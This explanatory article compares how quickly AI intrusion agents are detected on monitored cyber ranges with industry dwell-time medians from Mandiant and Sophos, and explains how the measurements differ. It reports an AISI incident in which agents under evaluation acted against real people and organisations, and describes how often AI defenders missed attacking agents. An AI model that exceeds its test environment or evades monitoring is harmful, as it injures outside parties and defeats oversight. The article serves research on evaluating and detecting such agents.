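# Comparing laboratory detection times for AI intruders with industry dwell times

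## The two measurements and why they are compared

Security firms use "dwell time" to mean the time from an intruder's first compromise of an organisation's computer network to the discovery of the intrusion. Investigators reconstruct it afterwards for each case and usually publish the median in days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, investigated in 2025.

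The other measurement, laboratory detection time, comes from tests of AI intrusion agents, which are language models with tools that carry out network intrusions with little or no human direction. Researchers run an agent in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for attack and defence tests. If a person or automated system is monitoring the range, the researchers can record the time from a defined start of the test to the first event that counts as detection in that test. This time is often minutes or hours.

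Both figures seem to describe how long an intruder goes unnoticed, so it is natural to set one beside the other.

### Two opposite readings

Mandiant's 14-day dwell time can be used to support opposite conclusions about AI agents. If the monitoring on a range flags an agent within an hour, the agent might seem hundreds of times easier to catch than the intruders in Mandiant's caseload, since 14 days contain 336 hours. But an agent may finish its attack in a few hours, and if organisations need two weeks to notice an intruder, they will notice the agent long after it has finished.

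A single experiment can support both readings, even though they contradict each other. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) ran an attacking agent 20 times against an AI defender, using five attacker profiles modelled on known state hacking groups, two simulated networks and two models as the defender. The defender took between 8 minutes and a little over 2 hours to notice the attack, except in three runs where it never did. In one of those three, the agent took over the network's domain, the central directory that governs accounts and machines, in 84 minutes. With correct arithmetic, someone could use the 8 minutes to claim that AI intruders get caught 2,520 times faster than the industry median, or the 84 minutes to claim that an agent could take over the network 240 times before the median organisation noticed.

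The first reading attributes to the agent a difference that may come from the defender or the test network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes how the defender works in the earlier set-up that *Synthetic APTs* builds on. This defender starts 30 minutes before the attacker, holds the network's documentation and administrator passwords, and checks logs and traffic in regular cycles. Company analysts don't get 30 minutes' notice of an attack. The choice of network mattered even more in the 20 runs. The agent compromised one of the two networks in all ten attempts, while every attempt on the other ended with the defender holding out or in a stalemate. Detecting an attack also doesn't guarantee stopping it. In one run, Balassone and colleagues recorded a detection within 21 minutes, but the agent still took four machines.

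The second reading wrongly treats 14 days as a fixed delay, when dwell time depends on what the intruder does. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for cyber espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired under false pretences. An extortionist, by contrast, ends the dwell time by sending a ransom demand. If an agent needs ten hours to reach that point, the dwell time will be about ten hours, regardless of the 14-day median.

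### How an intrusion unfolds and how defenders notice it

An intrusion begins with a foothold, the first machine or account that the intruder controls inside the network. The intruder then moves to other machines and accounts and eventually reaches an objective, such as copying data out, encrypting files for ransom, or staying on to spy. Many published speed figures cover only one part of this process. The security company ReliaQuest measures "breakout time", from first access to the first movement between machines. Its 2025 average was 34 minutes and its fastest case was four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Other firms measure the time from first access to the theft of data. Both figures measure the attacker's speed, and a victim could notice the intrusion before, during or long after either period.

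Noticing an intrusion also happens in stages, starting with telemetry, the logs and sensor records that people can use to notice an intrusion or reconstruct it later. Much of it comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on computers, raises alerts and can block some actions. An alert is an automatic notice that recorded activity matches a detection rule or model. An analyst or a program then decides whether the alert deserves investigation, a step called triage. If the investigation confirms an intrusion, the organisation declares an incident and begins its response.

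Many alerts are closed at triage. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on using language models to grade analysts' reports, includes a sample report of one. At 14:32 a monitoring system raises an alert for suspected entry through remote-access services. The analyst checks the logs, finds that approved vendors and the organisation's own engineers had logged in, and closes the alert as a false positive. If detection time were measured to the first alert, this false positive would count as a detection.

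A recent incident at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, illustrates the full sequence. On 28 July 2026, its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The team investigated, found that some of the agents under test had acted against real people and organisations, and declared a security incident. It contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. That hour is easy to misquote as dwell time, which would run from the first harmful action to when somebody saw the transfers.

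In a large organisation, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) watches the alerts and starts the response. Other organisations buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm continuously watches their systems. An incident response (IR) firm usually arrives after the intrusion is discovered, to investigate it and clean up. IR firms are the main source of published dwell times because they have the evidence needed to date the first compromise. Kutscher reports that the organisation noticed the intrusion first in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In the rest, the first warning came from outside the organisation. A cyber range seldom includes outside parties who could give such a warning.

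### Why dwell time comes as a median

The median is the middle value when intrusions are sorted by length, so half were detected sooner and half later. The mean, or ordinary average, is the total divided by the number of cases. The two are nearly equal for a quantity like adult height, but they differ widely for dwell time because many cases are short and a few are very long.

The mean dwell time is much longer than the 14-day median. According to Mandiant data summarised in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, 20% lasted 8 to 30 days, 27% lasted between 31 days and six months, 6% lasted between six months and a year, and 6% lasted longer than that. Even if every intrusion had lasted only the shortest time in its group, the mean would be about 40 days, nearly three times the median, and almost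 all of it would come from the longest two-fifths of intrusions.

A single extreme case can therefore raise the mean while barely changing the median. Kutscher mentions one family of malicious software with dwell times of nearly 400 days. It takes many slow cases to raise the median, and Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 days in the previous year's data to 14 to the number of long-undetected intrusions it handled in 2025.

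The median can also account for undetected attacks, an advantage that matters more in the laboratory. Three of the 20 runs in *Synthetic APTs* have no detection time because the defender never noticed the attack. Calculating a mean requires leaving these runs out, which makes the defender look faster than it was. The median can include them because they can be ranked as the slowest runs without an exact time.

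The median of fourteen days is a poor guess for any one intrusion because dwell times vary widely. Two in five intrusions are discovered within a week, and more than one in ten last over six months.

### Who sets the figures side by side

Some of the people who do so, such as Zhang, assess the risks of AI models before release. Zhang's paper proposes a standard way to describe the attackers that a developer should have in mind when testing a model. One of the six attributes is the time an attacker spends, in five grades from under 24 hours to six months or more. For cyber attacks, Zhang used Mandiant's dwell times to help set the grades, with the caveat that they are a proxy, and added fine divisions at the short end because AI may shorten an attack. The caveat is important because dwell time measures how long victims failed to notice an attacker, which is only loosely related to how long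 the attacker meant to stay. It is also important because a developer who is about to publish a model's weights would be relying on such tests for a decision that can't be reversed.

Policy researchers want the comparison for a related reason. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that faster agents leave defenders less time to detect and respond to attacks, and that governments should prioritize detection. They also write that policymakers have "almost no empirical basis" for judging how autonomous attacks are changing the threat. Laboratory tests might provide that basis, but some of the best-known ones measure attack and not detection. When AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, the network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off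 alerts. AISI therefore said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could beat well-defended systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports.

Defenders use figures for attack speed to plan their response. A consultant at Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told a conference that organisations unable to detect and respond to a breach within about an hour fall below an adequate standard. His evidence, reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI gives cybercriminals machine-speed attack capability*, was that attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes in a quarter of Unit 42's cases. Laboratory results can suggest much shorter targets. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs by four models against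 one deliberately vulnerable target, and reports about 30 seconds between the first scan and the first attempted break-in. The paper rightly limits that figure to its own set-up. A security chief's choice to plan around 30 seconds, an hour or 14 days determines how many analysts work nights and how much of the response is automated.

Public claims also describe AI speeding up attacks. In July 2026, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the security firm Sygnia's finding that agentic AI had cut a weeks-long attack to 72 hours. By September, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) had reported Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike's description of full intrusions in minutes.

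The most instructive published comparison is an older one by Unit 42 (2025), which simulated a ransomware attack with AI at every stage. The attack went from first compromise to data theft in 25 minutes, which Unit 42 called "a 100x increase in speed". It was comparing this with the mean time to data theft in its real cases, which had fallen from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. Two days divided by 25 minutes is about 115, so the arithmetic is correct. But this compares one simulation with the mean of a skewed distribution, and Unit 42 noted in the same article that one in five real cases took less than an hour. The simulated attack was a little over twice as fast as a 59-minute intrusion. Neither the 25 minutes nor the two days measures time to detection. Replacing the two days with the 14-day dwell time gives a factor of about 800, but that turns the comparison into a claim about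 detection, which the simulation did not measure.

Later that year, Palo Alto Networks (2025) wrote that "some attacks" reach their objectives in as little as 25 minutes. The summary of the company's *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026) applies the figure to ransomware attacks in general, "over 100 times faster than just three years ago". Neither sentence mentions a simulation. Real attacks may have become that fast by then, but a reader can't tell from the wording.

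It is easy to make the same mistake with real intrusions. In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, a human attacker used AI agents to get through a company's network in under ten hours, work that would normally take human operators "around two weeks". Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reported this as weeks of intrusion work in a single day. Two weeks is also the median dwell time, but this is a coincidence, because dwell time measures how long intruders are in a network before they are discovered, while Unit 42's figure is an estimate of labour.

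Some researchers decline to make the comparison. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) present a system that checks an AI agent's actions for harm after each step and takes roughly 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident. They wrote that dwell time is "not directly comparable to our measurements" because firms report it per breach and it often runs to days or months. This is plainly right for their system. The term can also mean different things in the two fields. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence of test networks, "dwell time" means the pause that the attacking agent leaves between its own steps, which was one second in one test.

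A detection time from a monitored cyber range resembles an industry dwell time because both involve an intruder in a network and somebody trying to notice. Comparing them takes several steps, and the order matters. The first is to establish what the firm or the laboratory recorded. The second is to adjust the two times so that they start and stop at similar events; until then, nobody can tell how much of the gap needs any other explanation. The third is to correct for the kinds of intrusion that each figure counts, and to allow for staffing, alert queues and gaps in monitoring, which slow real defenders in ways that a test may leave out. The fourth is to check the result against real intrusions by AI agents. The last is to word the conclusion, which should go no further than the earlier steps support.

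## How to read a published dwell-time figure

In 2026 two security firms published median dwell times for nearly the same twelve months. Mandiant's was 14 days, while *Nowhere, man* (2026), the yearly report of Sophos, a British company that sells both IR and MDR, gave 3 days. Both figures could be right, because the firms worked for different organisations, joined cases at different points and combined them in different proportions. Quoting either figure as "the industry dwell time" hides these differences.

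### What Mandiant's 14 days covers

Kutscher's figures come from targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025, so the "2026" dwell time describes 2025. Investigators can date the start of an intrusion only as accurately as the surviving logs allow.

Mandiant gives the size of this work as more than 500,000 hours, not as a number of intrusions, but the published percentages set a lower limit on that number. Intrusions that lasted five years or longer made up 0.2% of the total, and a single case out of fewer than 400 would round to at least 0.3%. The median is therefore based on at least 400 intrusions, so a few unusual cases can't move it far.

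Mandiant counts dwell time in days, a scale that shows little difference between an intruder caught after 40 minutes and one caught after ten hours. Most laboratory detection times fall within that range.

The 14-day figure also combines intrusions discovered in three ways. In 52% of the investigations, the organisation discovered the intrusion itself, after a median of 9 days, through an alert from its own security equipment or an employee who noticed something suspicious. In another 34%, an outside body such as the police, a security company or an industry partner notified the organisation, after a median of 25 days (a chart in the same report shows 26). In the remaining 14%, the attacker announced the intrusion, usually with a ransom note, after a median of 7 days.

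A cyber range with its own monitoring and no outside parties resembles the first of these situations, so 9 days is a better starting point for a comparison than 14. But the 9-day figure makes industry detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out every intrusion that the organisation's own monitoring missed until someone else revealed it.

Kutscher describes the 25 days for external notification as a significant increase from 11 days in 2024, but the comparison is doubtful. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a 2024 median of 26 days for notices from outside bodies and 5 days for notices from attackers. The 11-day figure probably pools the two, because it lies between them and Mandiant counts ransom notes as external in its long-running chart of discovery. If so, the like-for-like change is a decrease from 26 days to 25.

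The median dwell time in ransomware cases was 9 days. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, 8 when an outside body notified the organisation, and 12 when the organisation discovered the intrusion itself. Attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of cases. The longer median for internal discovery doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring was poor, because fast attackers send the ransom note before the organisation has had much chance to notice them, which leaves the slower attackers for it to discover.

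Espionage and the North Korean IT workers are at the other extreme, with a median of 122 days, and several of the IT workers went unnoticed for more than a year. The IT workers' cases don't involve the kind of break-in that a laboratory would assign to an AI intrusion agent, but they still count towards the 14-day figure.

### How Mandiant's median has changed

Mandiant's series begins with a median of 416 days for 2011. The table gives the medians in days, as listed by Kutscher, starting in 2015 because that is the first year with separate figures for internal and external discovery. Each year in the table is the year of the investigations, which is one year before the year in the report's title.

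| Year | All cases | Internal discovery | External discovery | Share discovered internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
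| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 (apparently without ransom notes) | 52% |

Most of the improvement in dwell time happened by 2020. The overall median fell from 146 days to 24 between 2015 and 2020, and the median for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves has stayed at 9 or 10 days since 2023. The claim that organisations are "getting faster every year", which was reasonable for 2020, is therefore no longer reasonable for 2025.

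Mandiant explains the recent changes largely by the mix of intrusions it investigated. When the median dropped from 16 days to 10 in 2023, Mandiant thought the likely cause was a larger share of ransomware, which made up 23% of incidents, up from 18% the year before (SiliconANGLE, 2024). SiliconANGLE took this to imply that ransomware is easier to detect, but the fact that attackers reveal themselves with ransom notes explains the drop at least as well.

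Mandiant blames long-undetected intrusions for the rise in dwell time from 11 days to 14. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, attributes those intrusions largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Kutscher's announcement for the company suggests instead that attackers have become more sophisticated, particularly at evading defences. Both explanations may be true, but the change in the mix of cases is easier to see in the figures. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8%, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%.

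The median dwell time rose between 2024 and 2025 because cases moved from the short end of the distribution into the middle. The share of intrusions discovered within a week fell from 45.1% to 41.5%, and the share lasting between eight days and six months grew from 41.5% to 46.8%. The share lasting over six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, so the higher median doesn't show that more intruders now stay hidden for years.

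The rise in the overall median is also puzzling, because averaging the medians for each source of detection would have led a reader to expect a fall. Internal discovery became more common, and its median fell from 10 days to 9. The median for notices from outside bodies fell from 26 days to 25. Only the median for attackers' own announcements rose, from 5 days to 7, and those are one case in seven.

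But the overall median depends on how many cases in each group lie on either side of it, and a group's own median gives little information about that. Suppose half of the internal cases end within 9 days in both years, but fewer of the remaining internal cases end by day 14 in the second year. The internal median stays the same and the overall median rises. So a reader can't work out the overall median from the group medians, or tell from the overall median which group has changed. The same problem applies to Sophos's figures.

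### What Sophos's 3 days covers

Sophos drew on 661 cases that its teams handled between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Its staff recorded all the investigations in a common format of 52 fields and excluded any cases they couldn't clarify. Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025) describes Sophos's dwell time as the time from the start of an attack to its detection. This is close to Mandiant's definition.

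Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, and those with 250 or fewer for 56%. How the cases reached Sophos probably matters more than the organisations' size. Sophos's *It takes two* (2025), the previous year's report, describes its two sources. IR cases come from organisations that don't have Sophos's MDR service and either call when they suspect an incident or come through an insurer. MDR cases come from customers whose systems Sophos already watches, and it is nearly always Sophos that tells the customer about the intrusion.

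In the 2026 report, 69% of the cases were managed detection and response (MDR) cases. The median dwell time was 2 days for MDR cases and 5 days for incident response cases, or 6 days if ransomware is excluded from the latter. The overall median of 3 days therefore describes a group in which an outside firm was already monitoring more than two-thirds of the victims.

This gives three candidates for "Sophos's dwell time", and the right one depends on the comparison. The 5 days from IR is the best match for Mandiant's 14 days, since both firms' investigators mostly arrive after somebody has noticed a problem. The remaining, almost threefold difference must come from other factors, including the mix of attacks. The 2 days from MDR is the best starting point for a comparison with a monitored cyber range. Even the MDR figure covers only critical cases that needed a response team, so it may leave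 out intrusions that software blocked on the first machine.

Sophos's written report gives median dwell times but, unlike Mandiant's, no distribution. Sophos publishes a redacted version of its case data on GitHub, so readers can calculate the spread around each median, which is worth doing before relying on the 3-day figure.

### Whether Sophos's median fell or rose

The press release for the 2026 report, Sophos (2026), said that median dwell time had "declined to three days". The report itself says the median "stabilized" at three days, then calls this a decrease in the next sentence. But Sophos's 2025 report gave an overall median of 2 days for 2024, so by Sophos's own figures the overall median rose by a day.

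The IR median did fall, from 7 days to 5. This is a 29% drop, the same percentage that Sophos mentions for its IR cases in 2026. Within IR, the median for cases without ransomware fell from 11.5 days to 6. Part of the drop may be due to Sophos starting to sell its IR team's time by the hour. Sophos suspects that this change explains a fourfold increase in cases of attempted business email compromise, in which an attacker misuses a company's email accounts. Customers who can pay to have a single suspicious signal checked are likely to call earlier.

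A change in the balance between Sophos's two services, IR and MDR, probably does not explain the rise in the overall median. In the 2025 report, ransomware accounted for 65% of IR cases in 2024, 29% of MDR cases and 40% of all cases, which implies that about 69% of the cases were MDR. The proportion in 2026 was the same.

That leaves the MDR cases as the most likely cause. In 2024 their median dwell time was 3 days for ransomware and 1 day for everything else, and ransomware made up fewer than half of the cases. The next year, the median for all MDR cases was 2 days. They seem to have lasted slightly longer, although we can't be sure from medians alone. The press release credits defenders with reacting faster, particularly in MDR environments, but the published medians don't show this.

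The rise in Sophos's overall median from 2 days to 3 is weak evidence of a real change, because a day is the smallest step on the scale and the two reports cover different populations. The 2026 cases include those of Secureworks, which Sophos acquired in February 2025, and the two reporting periods overlap by two months. The earlier fall from 4 days to 2, in 2024, is more misleading. Channel Insider attributes it mainly to the addition of MDR cases, which Sophos had previously left out. The three medians therefore come from differently composed sets of cases.

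Sophos's overall median dwell time rose from 2 days in 2024 to 3 days in the year to October 2025, while its median for incident response (IR) cases fell from 7 days to 5.

### Other times that firms publish

Security firms also publish times that have nothing to do with discovery, and articles often report these next to dwell time. The table lists the ones readers are most likely to see.

| Name | Starts with | Ends with | Latest figure |
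|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (Kutscher) | First compromise | Detection | Median 14 days |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | One group's first access | A second group's access | Median 22 seconds |
| Breakout time (ReliaQuest) | First access | First movement between machines | Average 34 minutes |
| Time to Active Directory (Sophos) | Access to the network | First attempt on the directory | Median 3.4 hours |
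| Time to exfiltration (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Theft of data | 78.83 hours |

The hand-off time is the easiest of these figures to misuse. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours. It is now 22 seconds because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The figure reflects how closely the groups cooperate, not how long an attack takes. The second group may wait for days before using its access.

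Sophos's figure of 3.4 hours, down from 11 hours in the previous report, is the time until the attacker first targets Active Directory (AD), the Microsoft software that runs a network's domain. The press release describes it as the time it takes "to get to the AD server", which is easy to misread as the time it takes to control the server. A laboratory that records when an agent takes over the domain is measuring a later event.

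Sophos also found that the time from this first attempt to detection had grown by 16%, but this does not show that detection slowed. If attackers try to access the directory about seven and a half hours sooner and defenders notice the intrusion at the same point as before, the interval grows by the same amount.

In Sophos's cases, data theft came 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. The 2025 report gives 72.98 hours and 2.7 hours for the same intervals. Victims who lost data tended to notice the attack within a few hours of the theft, after missing it for about three days. Perhaps the theft itself alerted them, or the encryption or ransom demand that followed. In any of these cases, the attacker's schedule would mostly determine the dwell time.

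IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* reports use another measure, the mean time to identify a breach. It covers nearly the same period as dwell time, but IBM's figure is a mean and Mandiant's is a median. If an article compares the two and concludes that one firm's clients are much slower to detect breaches, a good part of the difference may come from that mismatch.

Two figures with nearly the same name can differ widely. Kutscher gives Mandiant's estimated mean "time to exploit" for software vulnerabilities as minus 7 days, meaning that attackers now routinely exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. Sophos gives a median of 322 days between a vendor's advisory and the attacker's use of the flaw. Mandiant appears to date the first exploitation anywhere, while Sophos dates the use of the flaw in each of its own cases. The Sophos median also rests on 52 cases, more than two-thirds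 of which involved a single flaw in SonicWall's firewall software. Both numbers can be right, but neither measures how soon a victim notices an intruder.

### Questions to ask of a dwell-time figure

Before comparing a published dwell time with a laboratory result, a reader should be able to answer these questions. The answers are usually in the firm's full report but often missing from the press release.

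- What event ends the measured time? If it is anything other than discovery, the figure is not a dwell time.
- What counts as the start, and how did the investigators date it when the evidence was incomplete?
- Is the figure a median or a mean, and does the firm publish the distribution?
- Which months do the cases cover? The year in the title is usually the year after.
- How many intrusions are there, and which ones did the firm leave out?
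- Was the firm already watching the victim's systems, or did it arrive after the discovery?
- Who noticed the intrusion? If there is a separate median for internal discovery, does it suit the comparison better?
- How much of the caseload is ransomware, espionage or fraudulent employees?
- If the firm reports a rise or a fall, did it count the same kinds of case in both years, and does its previous report give the same earlier figure?
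- Is the difference larger than the unit? A change from 2 days to 3 may be a matter of hours.

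## How to read a laboratory detection time

Investigators of a real intrusion have to work out when it began from whatever logs survive, whereas laboratory researchers start the agent themselves and can record everything it does. But in many tests of AI intrusion agents, nobody in the network could have noticed the agent, so there is no detection time to report.

The first thing to look up in any test is therefore who or what was defending the network. Some cyber ranges have no defence. Others run security software whose alerts nobody reads. In a few, one AI agent defends the network while another attacks it. Human analysts could also defend it, as they do in real organisations.

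### Ranges with no defence

The best-known range of this kind is AISI's "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This test, mentioned earlier, did not penalize the model for setting off alerts, and the range also had no defensive tools.

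AISI plots these results as steps completed against tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The plots show how far an agent gets with a given amount of computing, not how long it takes. The only times AISI gives are estimates of how long a human expert would need. The estimate is 20 hours in the evaluation of Mythos Preview and 14 hours in the abstract of AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. These estimates don't measure how long an AI attack takes, so they shouldn't be compared with dwell times.

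The same applies to "Cooling Tower", AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, a later version of Mythos solved it in three of ten attempts, a success rate measured on an undefended range.

AISI recognised the limitation and said in the Mythos evaluation that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its next major range included some of these.

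### Security software that nobody watches

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces "Zero Energy", a cyber range that tests whether models can find a way through a network when nobody has deliberately planted one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and its corporate, management and research systems have separate directories of accounts and machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network, but without an account there, and has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

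GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

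These are real durations, unlike the estimates for The Last Ones, but they measure how long the agent took to reach its goal. The 15.4 hours doesn't measure how long the agent went unnoticed, because the range had no SOC and no person or AI to respond to an incident. It did run automatic endpoint protection, so an alert log could show when the software first flagged something, but not when a security team would have noticed the intrusion.

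The 15.4 hours also depend on the set-up. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked patches issued since September 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. These conditions probably made the attack faster or easier. But AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

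The time in a headline can also be unusually short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same 12 runs. Half of them took at least 15.4 hours, so five hours can only describe one of the fastest.

#### What a commercial EDR product records

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) shows how much can go wrong even when a laboratory keeps the alerts from its security software and takes the first one as the moment of detection. Prinos and Brush, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, ran the company's automated attack-testing product, NodeZero, 20 times against a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product. NodeZero ran from another machine on the same cloud network, and each attack took one to two hours.

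The language models in this study defended the network by choosing, between attacks, which of the EDR product's protective rules to switch on. They didn't watch the network during an attack, so the defence was automatic while it was under way. The results are counts and shares of the actions the product detected or blocked, and don't include detection times.

Prinos and Brush found that the product's telemetry suits analysts but not researchers who need exact measurements. For one family of rules, the product reports a given process at most once an hour and stamps the report with the time of the first occurrence. This matters little to an analyst who wants to know that something suspicious happened on a machine. But suppose a harmless action triggers a rule at 10:02 and the attack triggers it through the same process at 10:40. The record will show 10:02, and a laboratory might calculate a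 detection time 38 minutes too short, which could make it negative.

This is a realistic possibility. One of the rules that the models switched on, against the theft of passwords from memory, fired 55 times. An ordinary Windows service set it off 38 of those times, and Prinos and Brush concluded that the rule was mostly reacting to harmless activity. Neither that rule nor a second one logged a block within a minute of a matching action by NodeZero. The median gaps were between 8 and 24 minutes, about as long as some detection times that other laboratories publish.

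NodeZero kept its own records, which made it possible to check the EDR product's. In 15 cases NodeZero recorded that something had prevented one of its actions, and in two of those the EDR telemetry had no matching block. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show why a laboratory should keep the attacker's log as well as the defender's.

The product's behaviour also changed during the test. Its automatic response restricted a user account 111 times in an attack on 18 May, with none of the optional rules switched on, and 991 times in another on 20 May, although the researchers had changed nothing. This may be partly because alerts from earlier runs accumulate and raise a machine's risk rating, which makes the product respond more aggressively. In some early trials, it had shut down so much of the attack that the runs produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush later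 began clearing the alerts and resetting the risk ratings between runs, and accepted that some drift would remain.

Successive runs against a commercial product may not be true repeats, since the first nine may cause a faster response to the tenth. The product tested in the laboratory may also differ from the one companies use. Prinos and Brush turned off cloud-based protection in the product they tested because Microsoft updates that protection independently, which could have altered the results.

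### AI agents as defenders

The laboratory detection times of minutes or hours come from tests with AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) and the study of imitated hacking groups by Balassone and colleagues (June 2026) use the same two networks and share several authors, most of them at the Spanish company Alias Robotics. One network represents a technology company with about 20 machines. The other is a military exercise with about 15 machines across a healthcare provider and a government agency, and has stronger barriers between its parts.

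The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in every defended run. In the April study, it started on its own machine, outside the target network, with only the addresses of the outward-facing systems. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics develops. Either defender had access to alerts from Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system, and to other logs.

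The April study has one run for each combination of network and defender. The June study has five, with the agent imitating a different hacking group in each. The table gives the time from the attacker's start to the first detection, except in the June study, where the time is measured from the attacker's first action.

| Network and defender | April run | June runs with a time | June runs without a time |
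|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 21, 30, 49 and 121 minutes | 1 undetected |
| Company, alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 8, 35 and 120 minutes | 2 undetected |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 10, 14, 23, 35 and 90 minutes | None |
| Military, alias2-mini | Undetected | 16 minutes | 1 undetected, 3 "N/A" |

The last column matters as much as the times. Balassone and colleagues report three undetected attacks in their text, but their list of individual runs has four and marks another three as "N/A". The reasons for the "N/A" entries are a crash of the range's console, a defender session that ended before the agent broke through, and a stalemate. The last two are doubtful reasons for leaving out a time. The clock starts at the agent's first action, and in both runs the agent had scanned the network and tried passwords, so the defender had something to detect.

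The median detection time depends on how the reader treats the seven runs without a time. The median of the other 13 runs is 30 minutes. It rises to 35 minutes if the reader ranks the four undetected runs as the slowest, and to about 70 minutes if the three "N/A" runs also count as undetected.

#### Why one run isn't enough

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives some prominence to the finding that alias2-mini detected the attacker "10× faster" than Opus 4.6 on the company network. But alias2-mini took about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 about two hours, which makes it about six times faster. More importantly, each time comes from a single run.

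The June runs on the same network suggest the opposite. The Opus 4.6 defender missed one of five attacks and had a median detection time of 49 minutes, counting the missed attack as the slowest. The smaller model, alias2-mini, missed two and had a median of two hours. Across both networks, Opus 4.6 noticed the agent in nine of ten runs and alias2-mini in four. Five runs per combination are too few to settle which model is faster, particularly as the imitated group changed each time, but they are enough to show that the April comparison was unreliable. The April paper recommends statistical evaluation over single runs because AI defenders behave differently each time.

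The shortest time in the table, 8 minutes, also came from alias2-mini. A company could accurately quote that figure in an advertisement without mentioning that the same model missed other attacks, or that the agent in this run went on to take over all 12 machines, including the defender's own.

#### What stops the clock

Balassone and colleagues define detection as the defender's first alert, log entry or response, which are different stages of noticing an intrusion. The heading of their list of times omits log entries, so it's unclear which definition applies to each run. The language model that ran the agents also drafted the timelines from the logs, and a person then checked them. Most of the times are approximate.

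In the April run with Opus 4.6 on the military network, the monitoring system had raised 4,157 alerts by the time the defender detected the attack at 32 minutes. The first alert must have come earlier, so a laboratory that stopped the clock at that alert would have reported a shorter time. The defender took another 16 minutes to contain the attack, so a laboratory that timed the run to containment would have reported 48 minutes.

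The April run of alias2-mini on the company network has a similar ambiguity. In the paper's list of measurements, the time to first detection is about 20 minutes, but according to its text, the defender spotted suspicious connections within 54 seconds and blocked them on two machines. The two figures probably have different starting points, and either could appear in a headline as the detection time.

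#### Conditions that favour the defender

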